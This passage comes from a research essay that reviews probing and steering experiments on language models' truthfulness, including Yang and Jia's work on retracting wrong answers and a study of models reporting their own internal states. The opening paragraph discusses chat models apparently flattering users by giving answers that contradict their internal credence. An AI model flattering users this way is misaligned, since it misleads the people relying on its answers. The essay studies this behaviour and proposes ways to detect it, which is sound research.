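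The effects of later training also fit both readings. Probes trained on ordinary statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Approval-based fine-tuning may have led the models to represent this kind of falsehood in a separate part of their activations, where the probes miss it, or to give more weight to what the user says. To find out which, researchers would need to track a model's credence in one claim from before the user speaks until after the model answers. If the credence stays the same while the answer changes, the model is flattering the user.

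### Doubt that leads to checking

Someone who cares about accuracy also notices when they are probably wrong, and acts on it. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) looked for an internal state in models that serves this function. They asked models to name, for example, a politician born in New York City. A model might answer "Hillary Clinton", although in a separate conversation it can correctly say that she was born in Chicago. The researchers collected such errors, which the model had the knowledge to catch, and let it continue writing to see whether it would retract the answer.

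Three models with 7 or 8 billion weights took back only 1.5% to 26% of their wrong answers. To find out why, Yang and Jia trained a probe on right and wrong answers to ordinary trivia questions. On the answers tested for retraction, the probe predicted poorly which were correct, but predicted much better which ones the model would take back. The models usually failed to retract a wrong answer because, at that moment, they represented it as right.

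Yang and Jia then steered the activations at the last token of the answer. The models took back more than 70% of their answers when steered toward "wrong", and almost none when steered toward "right". Steering toward "wrong" also made the models keep writing. On one set of questions, Llama 3.1 8B normally stopped right after its answer in 74% of cases, but this fell to 0.2% with the steering. It often went on to mention the person's birthplace or profession, which it needed to check the answer.

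This is the closest of these experiments to showing a concern for accuracy, since a state that stands for "this is wrong" leads the model to gather relevant facts. But those facts had little influence on whether the model took back its answer. In a version where the researchers made the model continue its sentence, Llama took back 57% of its wrong answers without steering and 97% when steering added doubt. About half the answers in the test were right, and the paper's figures imply that it took back roughly 12% of the right ones without steering and 96% with it. Someone who doubted an answer, looked up the birthplace and found that it was New York would keep the answer, but the steered model usually withdrew it.

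Training can improve the state itself. After fine-tuning on examples of correct and incorrect answers, Llama took back 85% of its wrong answers on the same questions, up from 26%, and the original probe predicted more accurately which answers were right. The same steering still worked, so the training seems to have made the model's doubts more accurate rather than creating a separate habit of taking answers back. But the training also rewarded taking back wrong answers, and an instrument trained to report its own faults would do the same without caring about truth.

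Models can also report some of their internal states. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues showed a model 30 questions, each labeled from 1 to 3 for how dominant a certain answer had been in its activations, without explaining the labels. The model then labeled new questions. On questions of fact, Gemma and Llama were right 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. When the researchers inserted a false answer into Gemma's activations and left the text unchanged, Gemma gave that answer the highest label on 47% of questions, up from 17%. So its reports depended partly on its internal state. The researchers leave open how a model might use this ability to revise its beliefs.

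Finding a state inside a model that registers doubt doesn't necessarily let researchers control how well the model performs. *Confidence is Not Competence* (2025) reports that trying to isolate a model's belief about whether a problem is solvable, and use it to control the model's competence, leads to "a deep paradox".

None of these experiments tested whether a model's doubts lead it to give up anything for a better answer. Researchers could test this by using Yang and Jia's steering to raise a model's internal doubt about a claim that nobody will grade, then offering to sell it a report on that claim. If the model cares about truth, the added doubt should make it more willing to buy a useful report, but not a useless one. If doubt leads it to buy only when its current answer is unwelcome to the user, it is looking for a reason to agree with the user.
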